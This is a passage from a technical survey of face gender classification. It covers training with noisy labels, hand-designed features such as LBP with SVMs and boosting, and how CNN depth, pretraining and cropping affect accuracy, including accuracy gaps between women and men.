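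Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed a different rule for choosing which faces to learn from. They train two networks that differ only in their random starting weights:

1. Train both networks in the ordinary way for the first 5,000 steps.
2. From then on, show both of them the same 128 photographs and keep only those on which their outputs differ.
3. Correct both networks on these photographs, using the labels as usual.

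When the networks disagree about an image, one of them must be wrong, so there is something to learn whatever the label is. Disagreements become rarer as the networks improve, as mistakes do in training with correct labels. But if 10% of all labels are wrong at random, only about 10% of the labels on the images the networks disagree about are wrong, even late in training.

The table gives the results for the LFW training set that includes the ambiguous and unrecognised names. The noise layer is an earlier method that adds a layer to the network to estimate how likely a label is to be flipped. The results for the two-network method are those of the first network.

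| Method | Best step, average | Last step, men | Last step, women | Last step, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 94.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Noise layer | 92.9% | 93.3% | 89.8% | 91.5% |
| Two networks | 93.6% | 94.8% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Two networks with noise layer | 93.6% | 93.7% | 91.4% | 92.6% |

At the last training step, the two-network method was 3.3 points ahead of ordinary training, but at the best step it was only 1.4 points ahead. Much of its advantage therefore disappears if there are enough faces with checked labels to identify the best step and stop there. Bootstrapping, which replaces part of each label with the network's prediction, gave almost no improvement over ordinary training.

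For perceptrons, they proved a limit on the number of corrections. If a flat boundary separates the true classes and every label has the same chance μ of being flipped, the expected number of corrections is at most

3(4K + 1) ‖w\*‖² / (1 − 2μ)²

K is the length of the longer of the two starting weight vectors, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of a weight vector that classifies every face correctly with a margin of at least 1. The factor 1/(1 − 2μ)², which also appears in the data requirement above, is 1.56 at 10% noise and 25 at 40%.

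The proof shows that the corrections eventually stop, but not that the resulting classifier is good. Two identical networks never disagree, so they never learn anything. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also constructed a case in which two perceptrons with random starting weights almost certainly have a final error of at least one eighth, even though every label is correct. The two agree on some wrong answers from the start and never correct them. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz therefore train both networks normally for the first 5,000 steps. Noise tied to appearance could still cause the same problem in practice, because both networks could learn the same mistake during those steps.

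### Inferring which face the label belongs to

Franc and Cech deal with the cause of the wrong labels instead of limiting their effect. An IMDb picture with four faces has one label and one name, and the label is correct for the face that belongs to the named person. Their method, EM-CNN, treats the choice of face as an unknown and estimates it together with the classifier. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing the unknowns and refitting the model:

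1. For each face in a picture, the program multiplies two probabilities. One is based on how well the face matches a template of the named person, and the other is the probability the current CNN gives the picture's label for that face. It also considers the possibility that none of the faces is the right one.
2. It retrains the CNN on all the faces, giving each one a weight equal to its probability of being the right face, and updates the templates.

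The researchers repeated these steps ten times, using 859,198 detected faces and their 67,832 correctly labelled faces. They assumed that 10% of each named person's pictures contained no detected face of that person.

For example, a picture of an actress might show two faces. The template match gives the first face a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The CNN gives the label "female" a probability of 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The products are 0.57 and 0.02, so, leaving aside the possibility that neither is the actress, the first face gets a probability of about 97%. (The real labels combine gender with age, so the CNN's probabilities also depend on how old the faces look.)

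Franc and Cech compared EM-CNN with two simpler methods. The first, from Rothe and colleagues, uses only pictures with a single or clearly dominant face. The second takes the median of the face recognition features from each person's single-face pictures, then picks the face in every picture that is closest to that median.

| Training data | Faces | Gender error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled faces only | 67,832 | 4.88% |
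| Single or dominant face | 187,211 | 3.35% |
| Closest to the typical face | 301,871 | 2.73% |
| EM-CNN | 67,832 + 859,198 | 2.74% |

For gender, the simple median did as well as EM-CNN. But the median method depends on single-face pictures. When the researchers removed all of these from the training set, its error rose to 4.22%, while EM-CNN's stayed about the same, at 2.67%. EM-CNN is therefore useful mainly for collections of group pictures.

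The researchers also checked by hand how the methods chose a face in 480 pictures with several faces. EM-CNN handled 24.58% of the pictures incorrectly, and the median method 14.58%. EM-CNN does worse partly because it uses the age and gender label to choose, so it tends to pick a stranger who fits the label. This kind of mistake is mostly harmless for training a gender classifier, because a stranger of the right gender still has a correct gender label.

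### Removing doubtful photographs

The more common approach is to clean the dataset before training. Bešenić and colleagues did this automatically. For each person, their program finds the faces in all the pictures, converts them into face recognition features, groups similar faces and keeps only the largest group. This works if the person has several pictures and appears in them more often than anyone else. It doesn't work for the Wikipedia part of IMDB-WIKI, which mostly has one picture per person.

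The program removed 52% of the IMDb images, leaving 216,939. A network trained on these scored 96.71% on LFW, compared with 96.06% for one trained on all 452,261. The rule from the derivation could explain the difference: with 20% of labels wrong, 452,261 labels are only as useful as about 163,000 correct ones. When the researchers trained both networks further on hand-checked LFW faces, the gap narrowed, with scores of 96.84% and 96.36%.

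*FP-Age* introduced IMDB-Clean, which uses a similar method with some manual checks. A newer detector first finds all the faces in a person's pictures. The program then groups the faces, never putting two from the same picture in one group. Because the result depends on the order of the faces, it repeats the grouping in several random orders and keeps the largest group from any run. A human checks the cases where the second-largest group is more than 70% as large as the largest, of which there were 528. A final manual check removes obvious mistakes caused by wrong dates. The cleaned dataset has 287,683 images of 7,046 people.

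It is less clear whether this extra work is worthwhile. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023) trained the same type of network on IMDB-Clean and on the labels cleaned by Franc and Cech. The results for age were so similar that the paper called the choice arbitrary. Cleaned versions now commonly replace the original data. *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025), for example, uses IMDB-Clean because of the label noise in IMDB-WIKI.

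A third way to clean a dataset is to compare its labels with the output of an existing classifier. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) used Microsoft's face analysis service to estimate gender and age in 150,000 IMDb images. The researchers then removed doubtful images, including all those whose labelled and estimated ages differed by more than ten years, which left 60,000. Gender accuracy on the test images rose from 75% to 99%. If the test labels were cleaned too, better training can't be the main reason for the increase. Bešenić and colleagues' network went from 77% to 96% with no change in training, because they tested it on correct labels.

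Cleaning by agreement also removes correct labels on difficult faces. Bešenić and colleagues describe an earlier filter that was meant to remove people of the wrong age but mostly removed faces that were turned or partly hidden, because these looked least like the rest. Grouping by identity has a milder form of this problem, since a recognition program may not recognise an actor in heavy makeup. A classifier trained on the remaining photographs has fewer examples of the kind it is most likely to misclassify.

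### Face recognition

Face recognition researchers have found label noise more damaging. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, estimate that datasets of more than a million faces typically have over 30% noise. They cleaned parts of two such datasets by hand and trained networks to find a person's face among a million others. The best of three training methods put the right person first in 73.99% of cases with 8.6 million uncleaned images from MS-Celeb-1M, and in 73.53% with 1.76 million cleaned images. For MegaFace, the figures were 66.95% with all 4.7 million images and 68.88% with 1.5 million cleaned ones. Training on uncleaned data thus took three to five times as many images to get about the same result.

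The researchers also added noise to a clean dataset of 1.7 million faces. They gave 10%, 20% and 50% of the faces the name of another person in the dataset, and in a separate test replaced the same shares with faces of people who weren't in it. Wrong names reduced accuracy more than faces from outside the dataset did. In another experiment, they kept between 100,000 and one million clean images and added one, two or five times as many with wrong names. Accuracy stayed well below that of networks trained on the clean images alone.

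Wang and colleagues suspect that wrong labels do more harm when there are thousands of classes. A gender classifier has two classes with millions of faces each, so the correct labels easily outweigh the wrong ones. MegaFace has about seven images per person, so two or three wrong ones can be a large share of the images the network learns that person from. A photo of the wrong person is also always an error in face recognition, but about half of these photos would still have the right label for gender classification.

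However, the two tasks differ less when the gain from cleaning is measured as a share of the errors made before cleaning. Cleaning removed 16% of those errors for gender and between 8% and 16% for face recognition. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.14 points when a sample of the face recognition data was cleaned, compared with the 0.65 points that Bešenić and colleagues gained for gender, but the gender classifier had far fewer errors to remove.

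Gender classifiers can also help to clean face recognition data. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification*, predicted the gender of each face in a version of MS-Celeb-1M that had already been cleaned once. They ignored uncertain predictions, with a probability of "male" between 0.4 and 0.6. If more than 3% of a person's faces were then predicted to be the less common gender for that person, they removed all of that person's images. A recognition network retrained on the remaining images performed better at the strictest settings, which allow false matches for at most one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

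## Classifiers built on hand-designed image features

Until the mid-2010s, most face gender classifiers used image features chosen by researchers, and training only set the weights. These classifiers are shallow, meaning they have one learned step between the features and the output. CNNs, which learn their own features, have since replaced them for most purposes, but shallow classifiers had already reached 97–98% accuracy on web photographs.

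### Support vector machines on raw pixels

The simplest features are raw pixels. Moghaddam and Yang used 1,755 portraits from FERET, which were photographed under controlled conditions. A program aligned each face, evened out the contrast and cropped away nearly all the hair. Each 21-by-12-pixel image gave the classifier 252 brightness values, and the best SVM misclassified 3.4% of the faces.

An SVM with a curved boundary scores a new face x by comparing it with the training faces:

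f(x) = α₁y₁k(x, x₁) + α₂y₂k(x, x₂) + … + b

Here yᵢ is the label of training face xᵢ (+1 or −1), k is the kernel, and αᵢ is a weight set in training. Each training face shifts the result toward its own label, and shifts it more if it resembles the new face. Most weights end up at zero. The faces with nonzero weights, called support vectors, lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Moghaddam and Yang's SVM kept about 20% of the training faces, or roughly 300. Larger pictures changed the error rate by only about one percentage point, so the SVM didn't need fine details such as stubble.

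Two years later, Shakhnarovich, Viola and Moghaddam (2002) tried the same kind of SVM on photographs from the web in *A Unified Learning Framework for Real Time Face Detection & Classification*, and its error rate rose to 23%. They did not align the detected faces before classifying them, because alignment programs are slow and often fail on turned or blurred faces. Their own method, about 1,000 times faster than the SVM, had an error rate of 22%. Shan (2012), in *Learning local binary patterns for gender classification on real-world face images*, cites slightly different accuracies for the same experiment, 75.5% for the SVM and 79.0% for the faster method, and puts the collection at just over 3,500 faces. The SVM kept more than 3,000 support vectors, so it did little more than store its training set.

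Shakhnarovich and colleagues attribute much of the increase in error to the lack of alignment. A pixel is a useful feature only if it falls on the same part of the face in every photograph. In a picture 12 pixels wide, a shift of one pixel can put an eyelid where the eyebrow should be. Shan's results support this explanation, since an SVM on the raw pixels of aligned web faces scored 91.27%. But Shan also excluded turned faces and used larger pictures, so alignment may not account for the whole difference.

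### Local binary patterns

Raw pixels also change with the lighting. Local binary patterns (LBP) are less sensitive to it because they record only whether each neighbour of a pixel is at least as bright as the pixel itself. Take a patch of three by three pixels with these brightness values:

- top row: 52, 48, 55
- middle row: 70, **60**, 66
- bottom row: 88, 91, 60

The centre pixel has a brightness of 60. Going clockwise from the top left, each neighbour that is at least as bright as the centre adds its place value to the code:

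| Neighbour | Brightness | At least 60? | Place value | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 52 | no | 1 | 0 |
| Top | 48 | no | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 55 | no | 4 | 0 |
| Right | 66 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Bottom right | 60 | yes | 16 | 16 |
| Bottom | 91 | yes | 32 | 32 |
| Bottom left | 88 | yes | 64 | 64 |
| Left | 70 | yes | 128 | 128 |

The code is 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 248. It describes a dark area above a brighter one, such as the lower edge of an eyebrow. If stronger light adds 30 to all nine values, the code is still 248. But if noise lowers the bottom right pixel from 60 to 59, the code drops to 232. LBP codes are therefore robust to changes in lighting but unreliable in smooth areas like the cheeks, where neighbouring pixels have almost the same brightness.

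There are 256 possible codes, and most of them are rare. In the example, the answers change from "no" to "yes" once and back once around the circle. Codes with at most two such changes are called uniform, and they describe simple shapes such as edges and spots. There are 58 uniform codes. A run of "yes" answers can start in eight places and have seven lengths, which gives 56, and the other two are all "yes" and all "no". The remaining 198 codes share a single label, so each pixel gets one of 59 labels. Shan checked whether grouping these codes loses useful information and found that a classifier that could choose from all 256 codes did about as well. Of the first 50 features it selected, 97.2% were uniform codes.

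To turn the labels into features, Shan divided a face of 127 by 91 pixels into 42 regions and counted how often each of the 59 labels occurred in each region. The counts for a region form a histogram, and joining the 42 histograms, always in the same order, gives a list of 42 × 59 = 2,478 numbers. The number of pixels with code 248 near the left eyebrow is therefore a different feature from the number with code 248 on the chin. Within a region, the position of a pixel doesn't matter. If the whole face sits one pixel too far to the left, only the pixels at the edges of the regions move into a different histogram, so most of the counts barely change.

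The eight neighbours can also lie on a larger circle around the centre pixel, which captures coarser patterns. Multi-scale LBP combines the histograms for several circle sizes.

### Choosing features by boosting

Shan used eight circle sizes and 725 overlapping regions of different sizes, which gives 725 × 59 × 8 = 342,200 features per face. With only about 6,000 training faces, many of these features will seem to separate men from women by chance. Shan therefore used AdaBoost to select 500 features.

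Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing. In this case, a weak classifier compares a single feature with a threshold. For example, it might output "male" if code 248 occurs more than 12 times near the left eyebrow. The procedure is:

1. Give every training face the same weight.
2. Try every feature with every useful threshold, and choose the weak classifier with the lowest weighted error e.
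3. Give its output a voting weight of ½ ln((1 − e)/e).
4. Increase the weights of the faces it misclassified, reduce the others, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are ten training faces, each with a weight of 0.1, and the best weak classifier misclassifies three of them. Its error is 0.3 and its voting weight is 0.42. Step 4 then raises the weight of each misclassified face to about 0.167 and lowers the weight of each other face to about 0.071, so that the three together count as much as the other seven. A second weak classifier that made the same three mistakes would now have an error of 50%, so the procedure has to find one that does better on these faces.

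The final classifier adds up the weighted votes of the weak classifiers. Each round adds one weak classifier, so stopping after 500 rounds leaves at most 500 features to compute for a new face. These aren't necessarily the best possible set of 500, because the procedure never reconsiders an earlier choice.

Shakhnarovich and colleagues used the same method with simpler features, the differences in total brightness between neighbouring rectangles. A 24 by 24 pixel picture has 190,800 of these. The first features that boosting selected had error rates between 30% and 40%, and later ones were above 40%. A classifier with a 40% error rate gets a voting weight of 0.20, about half the weight of one with a 30% error rate.

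Boosting is risky for weakly labelled photographs. If a clearly female face is labelled "male", most good weak classifiers will classify it as female. Boosting treats this as an error, so it keeps increasing the photograph's weight in training. This was less of a concern for Shan, who labelled the faces by hand.

### Shan's results on web photographs

Shan selected 7,443 faces from LFW, 2,943 of women and 4,500 of men, leaving out faces that weren't close to frontal or whose gender was hard to establish. Shan divided the faces into five folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had served as the test set. All photographs of a person were in the same fold, so nobody appeared in both the training and the test photographs.

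| Features | Number | Classifier | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 2,944 | SVM | 86.89% | 94.13% | 91.27% |
| Standard LBP | 2,478 | SVM | 89.78% | 95.73% | 93.38% |
| Boosted LBP | 500 | AdaBoost | 91.98% | 95.98% | 94.40% |
| Boosted LBP | 500 | SVM | 92.02% | 96.64% | 94.81% |

The best classifier made about 386 errors, compared with about 650 for raw pixels. It used far fewer features than the raw-pixel and standard LBP classifiers, but it was better because boosting could choose from more regions and circle sizes. When boosting had only the 2,478 standard features to choose from, its best 500 scored 90.7%, worse than the SVM that used all of them. Accuracy rose to 92.6% with eight circle sizes to choose from, and to 94.40% with the 725 regions as well. Replacing AdaBoost's vote with an SVM added only 0.41 points, less than the typical variation between folds.

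Most of the selected features came from the area around and above the eyes.

All four classifiers did worse on women, which Shan suggests may be because the training data contained more men. The error rate for women was 2.2 to 2.4 times the rate for men in all three SVM results, even though the overall error rate fell by 40% from the worst SVM to the best. Better features therefore reduced errors by about the same proportion for both groups. This fits Shan's explanation, since the mix of men and women was the same each time, but it would also fit if women's faces were harder to classify. Training on equal numbers of men and women would have tested Shan's explanation directly.

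### Four million faces and 60,000 features

An SVM with a curved boundary becomes impractical with millions of training faces, because it has to compare every new photograph with each of its support vectors, the training faces it keeps. Shan's best SVM kept 40–44% of its training faces. At that rate, an SVM trained on four million faces would keep at least 1.6 million. A linear classifier needs only one weight per feature, however many faces it was trained on.

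Jia and Cristianini therefore trained linear classifiers on more than 60,000 multi-scale LBP features, using C-Pegasos, their variant of Pegasos that limits the effect of doubtful labels. More features make a linear classifier more powerful, but also make overfitting easier. With 60,000 features and only 6,000 faces, a linear classifier can usually separate the training faces perfectly even if their labels are random. Four million faces provide almost 70 per feature, so a classifier that fits them well is much more likely to reflect real differences between men and women.

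Jia and Cristianini combined several linear classifiers into an ensemble. This helps when the classifiers make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. They report that the ensemble classified 96.86% of 10,147 LFW faces correctly, with about 319 errors. They trained it on images from web searches, whereas Shan trained on other photographs from LFW.

The same group later used this type of classifier on news photographs. In *Women Are Seen More than Heard in Online Newspapers*, Jia and colleagues give its LFW accuracy as 96.37%, half a point lower, without explaining the difference. They describe its performance as balanced across genders but give no separate figures for women and men. Balanced performance would support Shan's explanation for the gap, because the training images came from searches for equal numbers of male and female names. News photographs are often small,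 so in *Measuring Gender Bias in News Images*, Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2015) also tested the classifier on LFW faces rescaled to the sizes they expected in the news. Its accuracy was still over 95%.

### Where the gain over Shan came from

Jia and Cristianini's result is 2.05 points higher than Shan's, but they used different training data, different features and different test faces.

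The choice of test faces can't explain the gain, and probably makes it look smaller than it was. Shan had picked out mostly frontal, unambiguous faces, a selection that Jia and colleagues call easy. If all 7,443 of Shan's faces were among the 10,147 in the Bristol test, and all 319 of the ensemble's errors were on those faces, it would still have scored 95.7% on them, compared with Shan's 94.81%. If many of the errors were instead on the harder faces that Shan left out, the real gain was larger than two points.

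Better features could have produced a gain of this size without any additional data. In 2014, Ren and Li reported 98.01% accuracy on 6,840 LFW faces in *Gender Recognition using Complexity-Aware Local Features*, also using five folds with each person in only one. They trained on fewer than 6,000 faces for each test. They combined three kinds of hand-designed features. SIFT and HOG count the directions of edges in small parts of the picture, and Gabor filters respond to stripes of a particular width and direction.

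| Features | Accuracy on the same 6,840 faces |
|---|---|
| HOG | 93.23% |
| SIFT | 94.62% |
| Gabor | 94.94% |
| SIFT and Gabor | 96.97% |
| All three | 98.01% |

The best single kind of feature did about as well as Shan's LBP features, and using all three kinds together added another three points. Ren and Li's selection had 603 fewer women than Shan's and left out small and heavily covered faces, so their 98.01% isn't directly comparable with Shan's result or the Bristol one. But the rows of the table are comparable with each other, and changing only the features raised accuracy by more than the 2.05 points in question.

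There is also evidence that the training data mattered. Jia and colleagues later trained a small CNN on the same four million faces, and it scored 95.80% on the same 10,147 test faces. It used no LBP features and its input images were only 32 by 32 pixels, yet it also beat Shan's result, on a harder test set. Dago-Casas and colleagues trained a classifier with hand-designed features on a different collection, and it scored 89.77% on 13,088 LFW faces. If the Bristol test faces were all among these, the Bristol ensemble would have needed to classify only about 65% of the other 2,941 correctly to match that score. This suggests a large advantage for the ensemble, but again both the features and the training data differed.

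To separate the two effects, researchers could train Shan's 500-feature classifier and the Bristol classifier each once on 6,000 web images and once on all four million, then test all four versions on the same LFW faces. The small set should be a random sample of the large one. If it came from LFW, its cleaner labels and its similarity to the test photographs would also affect the result. Intermediate sizes, such as 60,000 and 600,000 images, would show whether accuracy was still rising at four million.

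Most of the gain in accuracy may depend on having both more data and more features, which would make it hard to credit a separate share to each. For example, a classifier with 500 features might improve little after the first 100,000 faces, while one with 60,000 features might do badly when trained on 6,000 faces but improve steadily with more.

### Speed and remaining uses

Hand-designed features need little computing power. Shakhnarovich and colleagues' system found, tracked and classified faces at ten video frames per second on an 800 MHz processor from around 2000. It also combined its outputs for the same person over many frames, which can correct occasional errors from blurred or badly lit frames.

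Ren and Li considered speed when selecting features. Their version of boosting penalizes features that are slow to compute, so it chooses one only if it improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty is small when the remaining faces are hard to classify, so the method uses slower features where they help most. This cut the time per face from 24.45 to 11.89 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor.

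Hand-designed features are therefore still a reasonable choice for cheap cameras and other devices with little computing power, or when only a few thousand labelled photographs are available and the faces are mostly frontal. In other settings, researchers now rarely design features by hand for this task. Linear classifiers are still common, however, because they work just as well on features learned by a neural network, as in the 2026 Adience experiment with CLIP.

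## Convolutional networks: depth, cropping and training-set size

CNNs, which learn their own features, were the usual choice for gender classification from about 2015 until transformers, a newer kind of network, began to compete with them.

### How a convolutional network processes a face

Convolution multiplies each pixel in a small patch of the picture by a weight and adds up the products. The grid of weights is called a filter. On the patch from the LBP example, a filter with weights of −1 across the top, 0 across the middle and +1 across the bottom gives (88 + 91 + 60) − (52 + 48 + 55) = 84. The result is high wherever a dark area lies above a brighter one, such as at the lower edge of an eyebrow. Like the LBP code, the result stays the same if stronger light adds 30 to every pixel. But if noise lowers the bottom right pixel by one, the result drops only to 83, whereas the LBP code fell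 by 16.

The network applies each filter at every position to map where the filter's pattern occurs, then sets negative values to zero. Using the same weights everywhere keeps their number small. A layer of 32 filters on a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 896 weights, but it would have about 100 million if every output had its own connection to every input.

Pooling then shrinks each map, usually by dividing it into two-by-two squares and keeping only the largest value in each. If an eyebrow moves by a pixel, the largest value often stays in the same square, so small shifts of the face matter less. The next layer applies its filters to these smaller maps, so it can combine several edges into a larger shape such as the corner of an eye.

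Antipov, Berrani and Dugelay (2015), in *Minimalistic CNN-based ensemble model for gender prediction from face images*, describe a network small enough to follow from start to finish:

1. The input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.
2. Two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, followed by pooling, produce 32 maps of 16 by 16 values.
3. Two more layers with 64 filters each, again followed by pooling, produce 64 maps of 8 by 8 values. Each value now depends on a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, half the width of the picture.
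4. A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all 4,096 values, reduces the maps to 16 features.
5. The last layer computes a score f from the 16 features and converts it into a probability of "male", 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

The last step is a linear classifier, and a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. The network learns the 16 features during training, whereas people designed the features in Shan's method. All the weights start out random. For each training photograph, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 2.30 for p = 0.1. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A filter for eyebrows, for example, develops only if it helps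 to tell the two labels apart.

### The first networks for the task

Levi and Hassner (2015), in *Age and Gender Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained one of the first CNNs for gender classification on the Flickr photographs of Adience. They had only about 12,000 training photographs at a time, so they kept the network simple, with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its accuracy of 86.8% is low by current standards, but it was a large improvement on these difficult photographs. Gajjar (2018), in *2B3C*, lists the best earlier result on Adience as 79.3%, from an SVM.

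Antipov and colleagues used a far larger collection, CASIA-WebFace, which was made for face recognition and contains 494,414 images of 10,575 actors and actresses from IMDb. The images came with names but no genders, so the researchers added a gender for each person from IMDb's records and by hand. This was practical because they labelled people instead of individual images, which took only about 10,000 decisions. The Viola–Jones detector found a face in 452,042 of the images, and they set aside 5% of these for validation.

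They started with a network of eight convolutional layers and an input of 128 by 128 pixels, then made it smaller until its accuracy on the validation faces fell. Going down to four layers and 32 by 32 pixels made no significant difference. Reducing the input to 16 by 16 pixels lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, and halving the number of filters also lowered it. But they could cut the fully connected layer from 512 outputs to 16. The final network has 131,154 weights, compared with 2.26 million at the start, and runs about 11 times faster.

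They then trained this small network three times from different random weights. A single copy was 96.94% accurate on average on the same 10,147 LFW faces that Jia and Cristianini used, and averaging the outputs of the three copies raised this to 97.31%. The linear LBP ensemble had scored 96.86% after training on about ten times as many images.

### Six, ten and sixteen layers

Jia and colleagues next trained CNNs of three depths on the 4,227,792 weakly labelled faces from their web searches. The names G6, G10 and G16 give the number of layers with weights. The first experiment used tight crops, and the second enlarged the area of each crop 1.5 times in both the training and the test photographs.

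| | G6 | G10 | G16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, in pixels | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
| Starting weights | random | face recognition | face recognition |
| Passes through the training faces | 36 | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy, tight crop | 95.80% | 96.94% | 98.25% |
| Accuracy, loose crop | 96.67% | 97.79% | 98.90% |

The best accuracy, 98.90%, means about 112 errors on the 10,147 test faces, compared with about 273 for the ensemble of three small networks. Jia and colleagues conclude that a deeper network does better than a shallower one on the same weakly labelled data.

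The experiment doesn't establish that depth was the reason. G10 and G16 also had inputs with 49 times as many pixels as G6's, and they started from VGG-Face, a network already trained to recognise faces, whereas G6 learned only from the gender labels. VGG-Face has 16 layers and was trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people (Özbulak, Aytar and Ekenel, 2016, *How Transferable are CNN-based Features for Age and Gender Classification?*).

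G10 and G16 had the same input size and started from the same pretrained model, VGG-Face, so comparing them is a better test of depth. With tight crops, G16 made about 43% fewer errors. But some of that advantage may come from the pretraining, which probably helped G16 more than G10. G16 has the same layers as VGG-Face, so nearly all of the pretrained weights could be reused unchanged. G10 has seven convolutional layers instead of 13, so a filter taken from the middle of VGG-Face would no longer receive the inputs it was trained on.

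G6 also did worse than the linear ensemble, by about one percentage point, although both were trained on the same four million faces. With tight crops, G10 beat the ensemble by 0.08 points, or eight faces, and only G16 was clearly better than hand-designed features.

Antipov, Baccouche and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Training of Convolutional Neural Networks for Face-Based Gender and Age Prediction*, tested depth and pretraining separately. They trained small networks from scratch on about 250,000 images from IMDB-WIKI, keeping only images whose labels they were confident about. Their private test set contained 3,540 non-celebrities, with 30 men and 30 women for each age from 12 to 70.

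| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional layers | none | 92.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers | none | 92.8% |
| 6 convolutional layers | none | 92.9% |
| 8 convolutional layers | none | 92.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | face recognition | 95.0% |
| VGG-16 (16 layers) | everyday objects | 96.8% |
| VGG-16 (16 layers) | face recognition | 97.1% |
| ResNet-50 (50 layers) | face recognition | 98.7% |

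The first four networks differ by at most 0.7 points, about 25 faces, which could easily be chance. Pretraining the four-layer network on face recognition cut its errors by 31% without adding a layer. Accuracy at estimating age, however, kept improving up to eight layers. The researchers conclude that a deep network starting from random weights learns little from gender classification because the task is too easy. A gender label has only two possible values, while an identity label in the VGG-Face data has 2,622, so a network has to learn more detailed features to predict identity. Training the four-layer network on gender and age together also raised its gender accuracy, to 93.9%, but gave no further gain after face-recognition pretraining.

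Depth may still matter in pretrained networks. VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, reached 96.8% and beat the four-layer network pretrained on faces. It also had larger inputs and many more filters, so this comparison doesn't isolate depth either. But pretraining on faces wasn't the main reason for VGG-16's lead, since using faces instead of ImageNet added only 0.3 points.

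Özbulak and colleagues had found a larger difference on Adience. In their test, Levi and Hassner's network, trained from scratch, scored 87.5%, an eight-layer network pretrained on ImageNet scored 90.5%, and VGG-Face scored 91.9%. They concluded that pretraining on a closely related task works better. Antipov and colleagues object that the two pretrained networks also had different architectures. Their own comparison used VGG-16 both times and suggests that much of the 1.4-point gap came from the architecture.

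Pretraining works best when it suits the crop as well as the task. In *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images*, networks did better on whole faces when pretrained to recognise whole faces, and better on eye crops when pretrained to recognise people by their eyes. Matching the pretraining to the crop improved gender results from eye crops by 10–15%.

Training G16 from random weights on the four million faces and comparing it with the pretrained version would directly test Jia and colleagues' conclusion. Training G6 on images of 224 by 224 pixels would show how much of the remaining difference came from resolution. Results from the small networks of 2015 suggest that little of it did.

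### What a looser crop adds

The second experiment is easier to interpret because only the crop changed for each network. The looser crop raised accuracy by 0.87 points for G6, 0.85 for G10 and 0.65 for G16. The relative reduction in errors grew with network size, from 21% for G6 to 37% for G16.

A crop with 1.5 times the area is only about 22% wider and taller. The researchers scaled the larger crops to the same input size, so the face took up fewer pixels. In G6, the part of the picture that had filled all 32 pixels of width now filled about 26. The surroundings must have contained enough useful information to outweigh this loss of detail.

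The added strip contains the edge of the face, some hair and perhaps a collar or background, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. Covering the hair in the loose crops could have tested whether hair did. A larger crop is also less likely to cut off the chin when the detector misplaces the box.

Castrillón-Santana, Lorenzo-Navarro and Ramón-Balmaseda (2015), in *Descriptors and regions of interest fusion for gender classification in the wild*, compared two crops that differed much more, using GROUPS, a collection of about 28,000 faces from group photographs. One crop showed only the face, and the other showed the head, shoulders and upper chest, scaled down so that the face had far fewer pixels. They classified both with SVMs on hand-designed features.

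| Crop and features | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, edge directions | 88.20% | 88.25% | 88.23% |
| Head and shoulders, edge directions | 83.69% | 88.11% | 85.93% |
| Face, three kinds of features | 88.98% | 89.38% | 89.18% |
| Face as above, plus two from head and shoulders | 91.05% | 92.26% | 91.65% |

The head-and-shoulders crop was worse by itself, but adding it to the face features removed 23% of the errors. It was also more robust to heavy random noise. Even at 16 by 16 pixels, with about three pixels between the eyes, it gave 75.31% accuracy. The area around the face is therefore most useful when the face is small or unclear, or when a classifier can combine it with a detailed view of the face.

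Accuracy with head and shoulders alone was more than four points lower for women than for men, but with the face crop it was nearly equal. Women with short or tied-back hair could account for this, although the researchers didn't test it. Many of the women whom all the classifiers got wrong were elderly, and others wore glasses or hats.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), classifiers correctly labelled 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. They correctly labelled 90% of lighter-skinned women with short hair. These groups contain different women, so something other than hair could explain the gaps. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the pictures. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) reports that hair length and facial hair influenced the errors in their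 experiment, but skin colour did not. Hair can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2018 study still found unequal accuracy when its classifier had no information about hair.

A tight crop doesn't remove all such cues. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) measured the share of a standard 112-by-112-pixel crop that shows the face, excluding hair and neck. For women the share was more often between 25% and 45%, and for men between 45% and 70%, largely because women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face. A classifier could therefore use the amount of visible skin to infer gender even in a crop meant for face recognition.

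Makeup is a cue in even the tightest crop. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows which regions and features a classifier relies on, and gives the example of a gender classifier trained on CelebA that used lipstick as a shortcut. Antipov and colleagues (2017) blurred one part of the face at a time, and their best gender network lost the most accuracy when the blur was around the eyes or the centre of the mouth. Some of that loss may come from hiding makeup rather than the shape of the face. Lipstick works well as a cue in celebrity portraits, but it misleads the classifier when a woman wears none or a man wears it.

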